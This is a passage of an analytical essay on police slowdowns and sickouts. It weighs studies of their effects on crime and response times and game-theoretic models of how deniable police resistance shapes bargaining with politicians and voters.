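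This does not completely refute Sullivan and O'Keeffe, because the slowdown winter still had the largest fall of the twelve. But if the slowdown had no effect and all twelve winters were alike, that winter would still have had a one in twelve chance, or about 8%, of having the largest fall. This is weak support for the claim that writing tickets causes burglaries, and other winters don't support it either. Summonses rose by 91% in the winter of 2015–16 as enforcement recovered and fell by 29% in 2017–18, and major crime did not change either time.

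Sullivan and O'Keeffe had no proper comparison group. They called their method difference-in-differences, which normally compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. But they treated the whole city as affected and compared it with itself a year earlier, so anything else that changed that winter could have produced the same result.

### The ecological fallacy

Some precincts cut summonses by 80% and others by only 10% to 20%, which makes a better test possible. If the slowdown reduced crime, crime should have fallen most where police cut back most. City totals cannot show whether it did, as an invented city with two precincts illustrates.

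| | Summonses, previous winter | Summonses, slowdown | Major crimes, previous winter | Major crimes, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precinct A | 1,000 | 200 (−80%) | 500 | 500 (no change) |
| Precinct B | 1,000 | 900 (−10%) | 500 | 440 (−12%) |
| Whole city | 2,000 | 1,100 (−45%) | 1,000 | 940 (−6%) |

The entire 6% fall in crime happened in precinct B, where police carried on almost as usual. Crime did not fall in precinct A, where they nearly stopped writing summonses. Someone who saw only the bottom row, with 45% fewer summonses and 6% less crime, might conclude that the slowdown helped. Statisticians call this mistake the *ecological fallacy*, which means assuming that a pattern in the totals for a group also holds among its parts.

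In New York, Chalfin and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much a precinct's police cut back and how much its crime changed, and they found the same when they divided the city into 2,163 much smaller areas. According to an earlier draft of theirs, police cut back most in Riverdale, the Bronx neighbourhood where tickets had dropped before the two officers' murders, and crime rose more there than almost anywhere else.

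A comparison of precincts could miss an effect that spread evenly across the city. If news of the slowdown had made New Yorkers everywhere less hostile to the police, crime might have fallen even in precincts where officers were still writing tickets. But Sullivan and O'Keeffe argue that enforcement itself provokes crime, and that effect ought to be strongest where enforcement changed most. The fall in crime was also concentrated in crimes inside people's homes, where police do not patrol, so it is unlikely that officers prevented more crime because they had more time to patrol the streets.

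Chalfin and colleagues published their re-analysis in the *Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* in 2024, and Sullivan and O'Keeffe do not appear to have published a reply. Chalfin said in *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania magazine Omnia, that crime "didn't change one way or another". The published paper makes the more careful claim that there is little evidence of a change in either direction. The data cover only seven weeks, and crime varies by several per cent between ordinary winters, so a rise or fall of 2% could easily have gone unnoticed.

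### Pullbacks that preceded more violence

Some other American cities fared worse after their police cut back. In Baltimore in 2015, officers did the bare minimum after prosecutors charged several colleagues over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man injured in police custody. ProPublica's *What can mayors do when the police stop doing their jobs* reports that drug crews took over new corners and settled old scores, and that homicides reached record levels. In Chicago, police made fewer stops after the release of a video of an officer killing Laquan McDonald, a Black teenager, and after a legal settlement added paperwork to every street stop. Gun violence then rose substantially.

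The police pullbacks may have caused some of this violence, but the events that made officers withdraw could also have caused it directly. Baltimore, for example, had just had riots. People who distrust the police may also be less willing to give evidence and more inclined to settle disputes themselves, even if officers work as hard as ever.

Researchers could compare neighbourhoods within Denver, where police cut their presence by half in 2020, during the pandemic and the protests over the murder of George Floyd. CU Boulder's *Police pullback linked to increases in crime* (2024) reports that property crime rose by 27.1% and violent crime by 14.3%. The pandemic changed so much else that these totals alone are weak evidence of the effect of policing. *When police pull back* (Nix, Huff and colleagues, 2024) adjusted for season, earlier trends and how much people moved around. It found that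 large cuts in stops were associated with more violent crime and large cuts in drug arrests with more property crime, while cuts in arrests for disorder made no difference. The results did not hold in every neighbourhood.

Two months after the Denver study appeared, a critic emailed its authors about problems replicating it and said they should retract it. Nix, Huff and colleagues (2025) describe the demand as "empirically misguided and premature". Even if the study's findings are right, Denver's police were responding to a pandemic and protests, not bargaining with the city, and they may have dropped work that a union would have told them to keep doing.

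### Why strikes do more harm than slowdowns

The biggest difference between a slowdown and a strike is that officers in a slowdown are still on duty. Chalfin and colleagues describe a consensus among researchers that having more police, and having them visible, reduces serious crime, while the benefit of making many minor arrests is much more doubtful. A robber who sees a patrol car cannot tell that the officers inside have stopped writing tickets, and they would probably still arrest him. Aziani points out that officers who avoid active police work can still deter crime by being present, which officers on strike cannot do.

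Officers who slow down can also drop their least useful work first. Aziani describes research by Shjarback and colleagues on 118 police departments in Missouri, where officers made fewer stops after the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson in 2014. Officers were more likely to find something in the stops they still made, and crime did not change appreciably. If police had been stopping many people for no good reason, cutting those stops would do the public very little harm.

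Replacements matter a great deal in a strike. The Brazilian estimates come from strikes during which soldiers patrolled, so a strike there with no replacements would presumably be deadlier. But even a very large absence does not always cause a crime wave. There was none during the New York sickout of 1971, when supervisors filled some of the gaps.

For crime to rise, criminals also have to know that the police are gone. Everyone hears about an open strike, and Guerra's daily figures suggest that people adjusted their estimate of the risk of arrest as the strikes went on. New Yorkers could read about the 2014–15 slowdown in the newspapers from late December, but the reports described police ignoring public drinking and double parking, which gave burglars no reason to think they were less likely to be arrested.

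The effect of a slowdown's length is less clear. A Brazilian gang could exploit a strike within two days, but people might take months to notice that police were making fewer stops and change their habits. The nine-month slowdown may have slightly increased assaults and larcenies, while the seven-week one had no detectable effect. This is consistent with harm that builds up slowly, but two slowdowns in one city, 17 years apart, are not enough to establish it.

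Crime statistics may also miss some of the harm. Police discover many minor offences themselves, so when they stop looking, recorded offences can fall even if actual offending rises. Major crimes are less affected because victims usually report them, and homicides are affected least. The evidence that strikes can be deadly is therefore more reliable than the evidence that slowdowns are harmless.

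### What a harmless slowdown costs the police

A slowdown is much safer for officers than a strike, but it is also safer for the city. If the union tries to keep public support by answering emergencies and arresting violent criminals, as New York's police did in 1997, it removes most of the danger that might have made the mayor give in.

A slowdown that does no visible harm can also undermine the police's argument for the work they have stopped doing. Chalfin and colleagues reject the claim that the slowdown reduced crime, but they still observe that "the sky did not fall" during seven weeks of drastically reduced enforcement. City councillors who already disliked broken windows policing could reasonably ask why they should pay officers to go back to it. Sullivan and O'Keeffe went further in a *Washington Post* article, arguing that less proactive policing had led to less crime.

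But tickets have purposes besides reducing serious crime. Traffic and parking tickets are meant to make roads safer and keep them clear, and residents may care about the minor disorder that increased in 1997. A few weeks without summonses also cannot show what would happen after several years. Even if most of the summonses were pointless, the city might still need as many officers, since the Brazilian strikes suggest that taking them off the street can be very dangerous. The slowdown is therefore a better argument for giving officers different work than for employing fewer of them.

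Studies like these come too late to help a mayor during a slowdown. Sullivan and O'Keeffe published theirs almost three years after the New York slowdown began, and the re-analysis appeared in a journal seven years after that. During the slowdown, the mayor has only the weekly crime figures, which can rise or fall noticeably for reasons unrelated to the police, as they did in six of the 11 ordinary winters. If crime happens to rise, residents may blame the mayor even if the slowdown didn't cause the increase. But the police can't count on an increase, and in the winter of 2014–15 the figures fell.

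## How deniability changes the bargaining

A slowdown can hurt a mayor even when crime stays flat, if residents notice worse service and blame city hall. Officers who deny they are protesting leave residents unsure whom to blame and are harder to punish. But the denial makes a deal harder to reach, because a union that says nothing unusual is happening can hardly announce what would end the slowdown.

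### Whom residents blame

In 2018 Steve Fletcher, a Minneapolis city council member, proposed cutting the police budget and then heard complaints that officers were slow to answer calls in his district. By his account, they turned up 45 minutes late and told people to "talk to your council member about why we can't". In *Political Power of Bureaucratic Agents* (2023), the political scientist Elisa Wirsching gives this as an example of what she calls leverage shirking, in which officials cut their effort so that voters will blame the politicians those officials oppose.

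The tactic works only if voters notice the bad service but are unsure who caused it. It also helps if politicians cannot easily sack the officials and a union can coordinate them. City police meet these conditions better than most public employees, since residents notice a late patrol car much sooner than slow work in a back office.

An example with invented numbers shows how much blame police can avoid. Suppose voters think there is a 30% chance that police are holding back. Service is bad 80% of the time if they are, and 30% of the time if they are not. There is then a 24% chance (0.3 × 0.8) that police are holding back and service is bad, and a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that service is bad for some other reason. After seeing bad service, voters should therefore put the chance that police are holding back at 0.24/0.45, or 53%, compared with 100% in a declared strike. The other 47% is the chance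 that the bad service has another cause, such as the mayor's policies, a shortage of officers or bad luck.

This protection doesn't last. If service is bad again the next month, and the two months are independent, the same calculation raises the figure from 53% to 75%. A third bad month raises it to 89%. Police with a reputation for slowdowns have less protection from the start. If voters started at 70%, one bad month would take them to 86%.

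Voters who don't suspect the police won't necessarily blame the mayor, because poor police service usually has several possible innocent explanations. In Minneapolis in 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, residents reported that police came late or not at all. The police chief, Medaria Arradondo, said many officers had left and a rise in violent incidents was keeping the rest busy for longer. Some council members suspected that police were punishing districts whose representatives wanted to cut or restructure the department. One of them, Phillipe Cunningham, said residents who asked why nobody had responded to reports of gunfire were told to contact him, according to Wirsching's *Appendix* to the same study. Both explanations could be true, since a department short of officers still has to decide which calls to answer last.

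Sometimes the innocent explanation for mass absences also supports the union's case. In August 2013, 83 firefighters in Washington, DC, called in sick on one day while they were opposing their chief's plan to change their shifts. The usual number was 20 to 30 a week. Officials called the illnesses suspicious, but the union said they showed that the chief's policies had left the department with too few firefighters.

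Wirsching argues that officials would gain nothing by secretly cutting their effort if voters could always tell when officials were to blame. In an earlier draft of *Political Power of Bureaucratic Agents*, Wirsching (2022) reasoned that such voters would never elect politicians whom the officials opposed, so there would be no conflict between them. The 2023 version adds a second possibility, that voters would see who was at fault and never punish the politician. This is an improvement, because Massachusetts voters did that when they re-elected Coolidge after the Boston strike.

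The argument applies only to pressure that depends on confusing voters about who is responsible. London's police won a large raise in 1918 by striking openly. A strike can succeed because the city badly needs its police back, whoever voters blame.

### The Heo–Wirsching model

*Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency* (Heo and Wirsching, 2025) uses game theory to work out when officials would secretly undermine a policy, given that voters know they might. The model covers any officials who deal directly with the public, and police are one of its main examples. The game has four steps and four players: a politician in office who favours a reform, an opponent who would repeal it, a typical voter, and the police, who dislike the reform.

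1. The politician decides whether to introduce the reform. It either works (ω = 1) or fails (ω = 0), with even odds, and the politician knows which. Keeping the old policy is worth a known amount, q, which lies between 0 and 1.
2. If the politician goes ahead, the police also learn whether the reform works. They then either do their jobs properly (b = 0) or undermine it (b = 1). Undermining it costs them c, which covers possible punishment, the effort of organising, and any guilt about letting the public down.
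3. The voter sees the quality of service, g = (1 − b)ω + η, where η is luck.
4. The voter re-elects the politician, who keeps the reform, or elects the opponent, who repeals it.

The voter never sees ω or b. If the police undermine a reform that works, the first part of the formula becomes zero, just as it does when a reform doesn't work, so the voter can only judge how likely each explanation is. Public statements don't help, because the politician would claim that the reform works and the police would claim that it doesn't, whatever the truth.

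The voter re-elects the politician if service reaches some minimum standard, g*. The police compare the cost of resisting with what they stand to gain, and they resist if

κ × [H(g*) − H(g* − 1)] ≥ c.

Here κ is how much they dislike the reform, on a scale from 0 to 1, and H(x) is the probability that luck falls below x. The part in square brackets is how far resistance lowers the politician's chance of re-election.

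The table illustrates this with invented standards, assuming that luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Voter's view of the reform | Minimum standard, g* | Chance of re-election if police work normally | Chance if they resist | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | −1.5 | 99% | 93% | 6 points |
| Torn | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| Strongly against | 2.5 | 7% | 1% | 6 points |

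If resisting costs 0.2, police facing an undecided voter will resist when κ is at least 0.52. In the other two rows, even police who hate the reform as much as possible won't resist, because the election is already nearly settled. Heo and Wirsching's first main result is that police are most likely to resist when voters are undecided about a reform.

In the basic model, the police undermine only reforms that work, because a failed reform already produces bad service and they can do nothing to make it worse. Real police could make it worse, but Heo and Wirsching find that their main conclusions hold as long as police can do less damage to a bad reform than to a good one.

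### How voters and politicians react

Heo and Wirsching find that when voters know resistance is possible, those who like the reform become more forgiving of the politician, while those who doubt it become harder to please. This is because service quality becomes a less reliable guide to whether the reform works, so voters rely more on what they already believed.

Suppose voters start out 50% sure that the reform works and infer nothing from the politician's decision to go ahead. With luck distributed as before, very bad service (g = −1) would lower their belief to 18% if they expect no police resistance, but only to 38% if they think police undermine half of all working reforms. A voter who needs to be at least 30% sure would vote for the opponent in the first case and re-elect the politician in the second. Very good service (g = 2) would raise the belief to 82% if voters expect no resistance,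 but only to 73% if they expect it, because a working reform would no longer reliably produce good service. A sceptic who needs to be 75% sure would then vote for the opponent instead of re-electing the politician.

Politicians who foresee resistance introduce more popular reforms that don't work, because they can blame the resistance if the reforms fail. Heo and Wirsching give the example of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, who restricted what schools could teach and which books they could keep. When schools removed harmless books, DeSantis accused school officials of deliberately misapplying the rules. Teachers had protested against the restrictions and sued over them, so they could not convincingly deny having a motive.

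The risk of police resistance deters politicians from unpopular reforms, including ones that would have worked. After George Floyd's murder, many American states considered limiting qualified immunity, a legal doctrine that protects officers from many civil rights lawsuits. Police unions bought newspaper advertisements warning that officers might hesitate to chase criminals. By October 2021, at least 35 of the state bills had failed. Heo and Wirsching think the fear of resistance contributed, but crime was rising and the unions were also lobbying as usual, so it is hard to know how much. When police can easily resist reforms of middling popularity, politicians can both drop good reforms and introduce bad ones.

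Being able to resist in secret can therefore hurt the police. When a reform is popular, they would be better off if they could credibly promise not to undermine it, since that would take away the politician's excuse. But once the reform is in place, they would want to break the promise, so nobody has reason to believe it.

The advantage moves back towards the police if voters expect the resistance to continue after the election. Suppose voters are 75% sure that a reform works and value the old policy at 0.6. They would normally keep the reform. But if they also expect police to undermine it 30% of the time, it is worth only 0.75 × 0.7, or about 0.53, so they vote to repeal it. They may know that the police are the problem, but they give in because a good policy is no use to them if police won't carry it out. In this version of the model, possible resistance always discourages reform.

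### How well the model fits real police disputes

The model describes fights over reforms, but many of the disputes in this history were about pay. When Detroit's officers called in sick in 1967, voters did not have to work out whether a new policy was good. The officers wanted the mayor to know that they were responsible and to pay them more. Heo and Wirsching also treat the police as a single group that chooses once, whereas New York's precincts cut back by very different amounts in 2014–15.

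Heo and Wirsching argue that even when newspapers report a slowdown, voters can see that service has fallen without knowing whether anyone intended it. The New York slowdown supports their argument, since even Commissioner Bratton was slow to call it deliberate.

Heo and Wirsching also consider a rival theory, in which police want everyone to see the slowdown because it shows how much the city needs them. They argue that police should then claim responsibility, but in practice police deny it. These denials are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem, because police also have a legal reason to deny a slowdown. New York's unions could have faced penalties for admitting to one even if they had no interest in confusing voters. Heo and Wirsching count punishment as part of the cost of resisting, but the police in their model cannot choose between an open strike and a hidden slowdown.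 The researchers leave that choice to future work.

### The saving on penalties

Officers can greatly reduce the pay they expect to lose by hiding a protest. Under a two-for-one rule like New York's, an officer who strikes openly for five days loses ten days' pay. If the officer instead takes five days of paid sick leave, and the city has a 10% chance of proving it was a protest, the loss is one day's pay on average. At $400 a day, that is an average loss of $400, compared with $4,000 for striking openly.

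The 10% is an illustration, and the real figure depends heavily on the law. Atlantic City failed to punish any of the 114 officers it accused of a sickout. New York's presumption against absent employees makes proof much easier. If it raised the chance of punishment to 80%, a sickout would cost an officer eight days' pay on average, not much less than a strike. A sickout also uses up sick days that an officer might need later.

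A city could try to make up for weak proof with harsher penalties. With a 10% chance of proof, it would need to fine each officer 100 days' pay for a sickout to cost officers as much, on average, as an open strike. A fine that large would be terribly unfair to an officer who really had been ill, and a judge would probably be reluctant to allow it without very strong evidence. Heavier penalties could therefore make proof even harder.

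A police chief may not want to act even on good evidence. Clark (2024), in *A Political-Economic Model of Police Administration*, analyses a chief who sets the rules, sees how an officer handles an incident, and then decides whether to keep the officer. Firing the officer leaves a vacancy that may be hard to fill, and unions press chiefs to protect their members, so the chief keeps some officers who would otherwise be fired. Clark concludes that the chief cannot credibly promise to fire everyone who breaks the rules, because officers know the chief may later prefer to keep them.

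The same applies to penalties for a slowdown. If a city with proof drops half its cases to get a settlement, the average cost of the sickout in the example falls from one day's pay to half a day's. Detroit cancelled its suspensions in 1967, and Tonawanda halved its fines. The threat of punishment is weaker still in a mass protest, because a chief can replace one officer more easily than a thousand.

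Clark is mainly concerned with officers who use too much force, but the model also includes officers who prefer to do too little. Stricter limits on force hardly affect them, since they rarely get near the limits. They are constrained instead by the risk that an incident will go so badly that the chief fires them. Officers in a slowdown largely avoid this risk by dropping tickets and minor stops, because skipping these seldom leads to an obvious disaster. The chief in Clark's model can also see what each situation called for, while a real chief has no record of the stops officers decided not to make.

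In Clark's model, better pay gives officers more to lose, so they respond more appropriately, including those inclined to do too little. Stronger job protection has an ambiguous effect on that last group. A city that wants to discourage slowdowns might therefore do better to concede on wages than on discipline, although Clark did not design the model to study organised protests.

### What a union gives up by denying a protest

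A striking union can publish its demands and promise that officers will return to work once they are met. A union that denies there is a slowdown can still complain about pay or discipline, but it can't openly say that officers will write tickets again if the mayor gives way. The mayor has to guess what would be enough to end the slowdown, as de Blasio did in 2014–15.

The mayor may also not realize that police are protesting. A moderate fall in tickets could result from snow, training or a busy month, and the more convincing these excuses are to a judge, the more likely the mayor is to believe them too. Wirsching points out that officials who cut their effort all the time would lose the value of the signal, because nobody can tell when police are angry if low output is normal.

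Unions get around this partly by making predictions instead of threats. In October 2021 John Catanzara, who led Chicago's largest police union, urged members to ignore the city's order to report whether they had been vaccinated against Covid. He predicted that the city would have half its police or fewer that weekend, and said that any consequences of the shortage would be something that "falls at the mayor's doorstep". He had thus told the mayor what the problem was, and voters whom to blame, before anything had happened. After proposed police cuts in Stockton, California, billboards carried a welcome to the state's second most dangerous city and a demand that it "stop laying off cops".

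A clear message to the mayor can also become evidence against the union, as the Nassau County bus drivers' union discovered. A union can avoid this by keeping quiet or by speaking to the mayor only in private, but then its members may not know what they are fighting for.

A union leader who denies organising a protest cannot easily promise to stop it, and a mayor has little reason to make a concession unless it will end the protest. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a slowdown will cost a city $15 million if it continues and a raise would cost $10 million. If the mayor is certain that the union can end the slowdown, the raise saves $5 million. If the mayor thinks the union has only a 50% chance of ending it, the raise prevents $7.5 million of losses on average, which is less than it costs, so the mayor should refuse. Such doubt can be justified, since Detroit's union controlled its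 sickout in 1967 but New York's did not in 1971. However, a union that proves its control as clearly as Detroit's did also gives a court good reason to think it organised the protest.

Members may also return to normal work. An officer in a slowdown can quietly start writing tickets again, perhaps to please a sergeant or earn overtime in court, and leave colleagues to keep up the pressure. Colleagues can't see this as easily as they can see someone cross a picket line in an open strike. Wirsching notes that officials acting alone are tempted to free-ride in this way, and that unions exist partly to overcome it. But a union that pretends there is no protest can't openly tell members to continue it. Officers in a small department can probably still work out who has stopped taking part, but this is much harder in a force of 35,000.

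Deniability helps police resist a change more than it helps them win a specific demand. Police who want a mayor to drop an unpopular reform may only need service to get worse and voters to blame the reform on their own. A 12% raise is harder to win this way, because police have to tell someone the figure and convince the mayor that they will go back to work if they get it.

### When defiance looks like obedience

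Police can also defy politicians by doing more than asked, particularly in their use of violence. *Voting with Their Guns* (2024) classifies how police respond when politicians try to change how much force officers use. It counts only force that kills or injures someone.

| | Police comply | Police defy |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians restrain violence | Peacekeeping | Sabotaging |
| Politicians encourage violence | Punishing | Shirking |

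Rio de Janeiro has had both kinds of compliance, first punishing and later peacekeeping. In the mid-1990s its governor offered police bonuses and promotions for "courageous" actions, and killings by police rose 63% in the first year. From 2008 the state stationed newly trained officers permanently in poor neighbourhoods and told them to avoid confrontations. Police killings fell from 1,330 in 2007 to 400 in 2013.

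Police in the province of Buenos Aires sabotaged reforms in the late 1990s by using more deadly force and letting their criminal associates commit violent crimes. The province went through 14 security ministers between 1996 and 2004, and most left because of police resistance. Such sabotage is also deniable, because police can say that a death was unavoidable in a fight with criminals.

*Voting with Their Guns* describes shirking as the rarest response, since people who join the police are usually more willing than others to use force. Its main example is Argentina, where the government gave federal forces more freedom to shoot in 2018. Killings by police in Greater Buenos Aires then fell from 116 to 91 the next year. This is weak evidence of defiance. Fewer police also died, which could mean that officers were avoiding danger, but the fall could also have been chance.

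Shirking in this sense means refusing to be violent, so it does not cover officers who stop writing parking tickets. The New York slowdown fits the table badly for another reason. De Blasio had promised less aggressive policing, and his officers responded by cutting arrests for minor offences far more than he had asked. Judged only by their actions, they were complying. A mayor who has called for restraint will find it awkward to complain that the police are too restrained, and officers can say they are only following his policy, as bus drivers who work to rule can say they are only following the rules.

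*Voting with Their Guns* predicts that police defiance will be short-lived, because either politicians replace the commanders and regain control or the police win and the policy changes. This makes sense when everybody can see the defiance. If politicians aren't sure that police are defying them, they have less reason to force a confrontation, and a slowdown can go on much longer. A slowdown in New York in 1997 lasted about nine months.

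## Evidence that police cut effort to punish politicians

Officers can deny that a slowdown is deliberate, which protects them in court and also makes it hard for researchers to establish their motives. Police who do less after a quarrel with politicians may be trying to punish them, but they may also be frightened, demoralised, short-staffed or slowed down by new rules. These causes often occur together. In the summer of 2020, American police faced a pandemic, mass protests, budget cuts and a rise in retirements, any of which could have reduced arrests or delayed patrol cars.

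Recorded stops can also fall further than actual stops if officers fill out fewer forms. After George Floyd's murder in May 2020, the share of stops for which Minneapolis police noted the person's race and gender fell from about 71% to 35%, according to a Justice Department report that Yogev (2024) cites in *Criminal Justice Reform*. Officers who skip part of a form may sometimes skip the whole form.

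Researchers can still make some progress, because each explanation implies a different pattern.

| Explanation | Where police should do less | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Wherever officers feel exposed, mostly in face-to-face work | After an attack, fading with time |
| Low morale | Wherever the unhappy officers work, especially in work they start themselves | After bad news, even if nobody can reverse it |
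| Too few officers | Throughout the area that shares the same patrol cars | As officers leave or overtime ends |
| New rules | Only in the work the rules cover | When the rules take effect |
| Expecting prosecutors to drop cases | Only for offences that prosecutors decline to charge | When charging policy changes |
| Deliberate pressure | In the districts of unfriendly politicians | Before a vote or an election, until the politician gives in or loses |

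A citywide fall in arrests fits every row. The more useful studies compare places or dates for which the rows predict different things.

### Police who lost their pay cases

New Jersey police could bargain over pay but could not strike. Under a 1977 law, the state sent deadlocked talks to *final-offer arbitration*, in which the arbitrator must choose either the union's proposed raise or the employer's. *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas 2006) compares what police did after winning and after losing 383 of these cases between 1978 and 1995. Unions asked for an average raise of 7.65% and employers offered 6.11%, so a typical loss cost officers about 1.5% of their pay.

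These rulings are close to a natural experiment because the winner depends largely on luck. Each side has good reason to move its offer towards what a neutral person would choose, so the final offers already reflect the facts of the case. Before the rulings, police who would later lose were solving about 122 crimes a month per 100,000 residents, and police who would later win about 119. Fear, short staffing and new rules were no more likely to affect the losing police in the month of the ruling, so the ruling itself is the likely cause of any gap that opened afterwards.

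Mas found that police who won later cleared 12% more crimes by arrest, per head of population, than police who lost. In the study's average town, with about 21,000 people, that is roughly three more crimes solved each month. Reported crime was 5.5% higher after a loss. People arrested by the losing officers were also less likely to go to prison than people facing similar charges elsewhere, and they got shorter sentences, perhaps because the officers had put less work into helping prosecutors.

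The gap also grew the further the award fell below what the union had requested. Suppose police in two towns both get a 6% raise, but one union had asked for 7% and the other for 9%. Mas's results imply that arrests will fall further in the town whose union asked for 9%. Among police who won, it made no difference how low the employer's rejected offer had been.

This is good evidence that police withhold effort when they feel badly treated, but much weaker evidence that they do so as part of a political plan. The award was binding, so solving fewer crimes could not change it, and the arbitrator who had disappointed the officers was not elected. Contracts lasted only about two years, so a union might have wanted to discourage its employer from making low offers in the next talks. A slowdown would have been easy to organise, because bargaining units averaged 43 officers. But disappointment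 explains the same pattern without any coordination.

### New York's divided vote

Researchers can detect political pressure only if police treat some politicians' voters worse than others'. New York provided a test on June 30, 2020, when the City Council voted 32 to 17 for a budget that was supposed to cut $1 billion from the police. It cut $415 million, mostly from overtime, and the city cancelled a class of about 1,160 recruits. The council had passed its previous three budgets unanimously, so this vote made it unusually clear to the police which members had opposed them. The Police Benevolent Association had already warned that if the council moved police duties to other agencies, council members would "bear the blame for every victim".

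Wirsching tested the theory of leverage shirking by checking whether response times rose more in the 32 districts whose members had backed the cut than in the 17 whose members had opposed it. The test used more than nine million entries in the city's 911 records from January 2020 to June 2021.

Two comparisons help to exclude other causes. Council boundaries cut across police precincts, and 62 of the 77 precincts cover parts of both kinds of district. One precinct's commander assigns cars to both parts, so losing officers or overtime should slow both. Wirsching also used the fire department's response times to medical emergencies, because heavier traffic would delay ambulances as well as patrol cars, and the fire department had no budget cut to resent. The extra delay that remains is

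The estimate is the police change in districts for the cut minus the police change in districts against it, less the same difference for the fire department.

Wirsching's 2022 draft estimated this at about 90 seconds, and the 2023 version gives 1.48 minutes, or 11% of the average response time. Most of the checks in the later *Appendix* give between 0.9 and 1.4 minutes. The 95% range around 1.48 minutes is wide, running from about two seconds to almost three minutes.

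More than half of the police officers' entries recorded something they had come across themselves, with a response time of almost zero. If the extra delay fell on people who had phoned for help, their added wait was longer than the average increase.

### How much depends on the firefighters

The *Appendix* gives separate figures for the two departments, which make the result look less secure. The table shows how much more response times rose, in minutes, in districts that backed the cut than in districts that opposed it. The police figure without March is the sum of the other two figures in its column.

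| | All months | Without March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Police | +0.68 | +0.65 |
| Fire department | −0.81 | −0.35 |
| Gap between them | 1.49 | 1.00 |

Police slowed by only about 40 seconds more in districts whose council member had backed the cut, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twelve. The rest of the 90 seconds comes from the fire department, which got faster in those districts relative to the others. If the ambulances got faster because traffic was lighter, the police should have benefited too, and 90 seconds would be the right measure of how far police fell behind.

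But leaving out March 2020 removes more than half of the change in the fire department's response times and hardly affects the police. Covid hit New York that month, and the districts that backed the cut had larger Black populations and more crime. The pandemic may have overwhelmed ambulances there first, which would make their later recovery look like a general improvement in travel times. Ambulance response times also rose by about 1.6 minutes more in districts with white council members than elsewhere, while police times barely differed. Ambulance times seem to have changed for reasons that didn't affect the police, so they are an imperfect guide to what police response times would have been without the vote. The extra police delay was probably between 40 and 90 seconds.

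A comparison that doesn't use the fire department supports the higher figure. Wirsching looked at police calls within about 200 metres of a boundary between a district whose member supported the cut and one whose member opposed it. Before the vote, police arrived 2.8 minutes sooner on the supporter's side. Afterwards they arrived only 1.4 minutes sooner, a relative slowdown of about a minute and a half on that side. But such a large gap before the vote is odd for homes so close together in the same precinct. Something else evidently distinguished the two sides, and it could have changed during the year.

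Police also slowed down by about 2.5 minutes relative to the fire department in districts whose members had voted against the cut. Officers had no reason to punish those members. By Wirsching's own estimates, therefore, most of the decline in New York's police service after June 2020 was not aimed at individual politicians. Less overtime and fewer officers could account for much of it, as could general anger at City Hall.

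### Rival explanations in New York

The extra delay was concentrated in calls that already took a long time. At the 95th percentile, meaning a wait longer than 95% of others, response times rose by 15%, or 6.7 minutes, while quicker responses hardly changed. Long waits are typical of disputes, car accidents and crimes that are already over. Officers who wanted to slow down safely would delay these calls, but so would a dispatcher who was short of cars. The precinct comparison favours pressure on politicians as the explanation, since a shortage should have delayed such calls on both sides of a council boundary.

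A rise in shootings could have kept officers busier in the districts that backed the cut, which had more crime to begin with. Wirsching adjusted for shootings, crime complaints and the number of calls, and the result barely changed. Adjusting for 1,989 protests about policing also made little difference. Police in those districts still made as many arrests relative to reported crimes as before, unlike the disappointed officers in New Jersey, so if they were punishing council members, they did it by arriving late.

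Low morale is harder to exclude as an explanation. Wirsching reasons that officers who were unhappy or anxious to avoid trouble would initiate less work themselves, and found that such work did not fall more in the districts that backed the cut. The precinct comparison also helps, because officers who cover both sides of a boundary have the same morale on both. But an officer may dislike working in a neighbourhood where residents have been protesting against the police, and may drive there more slowly for that reason, without intending to punish its council member. Protest counts account for this only roughly.

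The timing is also ambiguous. The gap between the two kinds of district seems to have opened in June, before the vote. Council leaders announced the $1 billion target on June 12 and many members made their intentions public around then, so police could have been trying to change votes. The gap could equally have been an after-effect of the Floyd protests, which peaked in early June. Wirsching left out calls from May 30 to June 15 for that reason, and including them lowers the estimate to about 1.2 minutes.

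In the 2022 draft, the delays clustered in the districts of members who could run again, which is the best evidence of an electoral motive. Only 13 of the 32 members who backed the cut were free of term limits. Term limits would matter to officers hoping to influence an election, but not to officers who were simply demoralised. The later *Appendix* does not repeat this test, so the finding deserves less weight than the main result.

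It is also unclear who would have carried out the plan. Patrol officers would have needed to know which council district an address was in and how its member had voted. Precinct commanders could have done this more easily by moving cars, but the police department refused Wirsching's request for its deployment records. The unions did campaign against these members, and the lieutenants' union set up a video outside one member's office accusing him of voting to defund the police. When two politicians called for an investigation into a possible slowdown in September 2020, the unions responded with personal insults. But nobody has produced a message from 2020 like the one in December 2014 telling officers to avoid unnecessary arrests.

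The delays may have hurt council members who supported the budget cut. In Gallup polls, the share of New Yorkers naming crime as one of the country's most important problems rose by about six percentage points more in districts whose members had backed it. In the 2021 primaries, incumbents who had supported the cut lost 16 points more of the vote than incumbents who had opposed it. But these figures rest on 808 survey answers and nine districts, and Wirsching treats them only as suggestive. Voters may also have disliked the cut itself.

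### Minneapolis

To repeat the test in a second city, Wirsching considered nine that had made large cuts in 2020. Only Minneapolis was suitable. In the other eight, the vote was unanimous or nearly so, the disagreement was about something else, or council members represented the whole city instead of districts. The Minneapolis council cut $8 million from the police in December 2020 and voted 7 to 6 to keep the force's authorised size at 888 officers instead of lowering it to 750.

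Afterwards, police made 4% fewer stops and took about two minutes longer to answer calls in the six districts whose members had wanted the smaller force, compared with the other seven. With only 13 districts, neither difference is statistically significant. Chance would produce a difference in stops this large about 65% of the time, and a difference in response times this large about 20% of the time. Wirsching calculates that the study could reliably have detected only a 40% fall in stops or a delay of more than 11 minutes. Both differences are in the direction Wirsching expected, but they add very little to the evidence from New York.

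Wirsching's interpretation of the stops also has a problem. In New York, work that officers start themselves did not fall, and this counted against low morale as the explanation. In Minneapolis, the same sort of work did fall, and this counts as evidence of political pressure. But if demoralised officers stop looking for trouble, low morale explains the Minneapolis result at least as well.

Officers' remarks to residents are more direct evidence of intent than any of these numbers. Police in Seattle reportedly blamed politicians much as those in Minneapolis had. Lisa Herbold, a Seattle council member, said she constantly heard from residents whom police had told that "the council has tied their hands". But an officer who is late because of a real shortage of officers might say the same thing.

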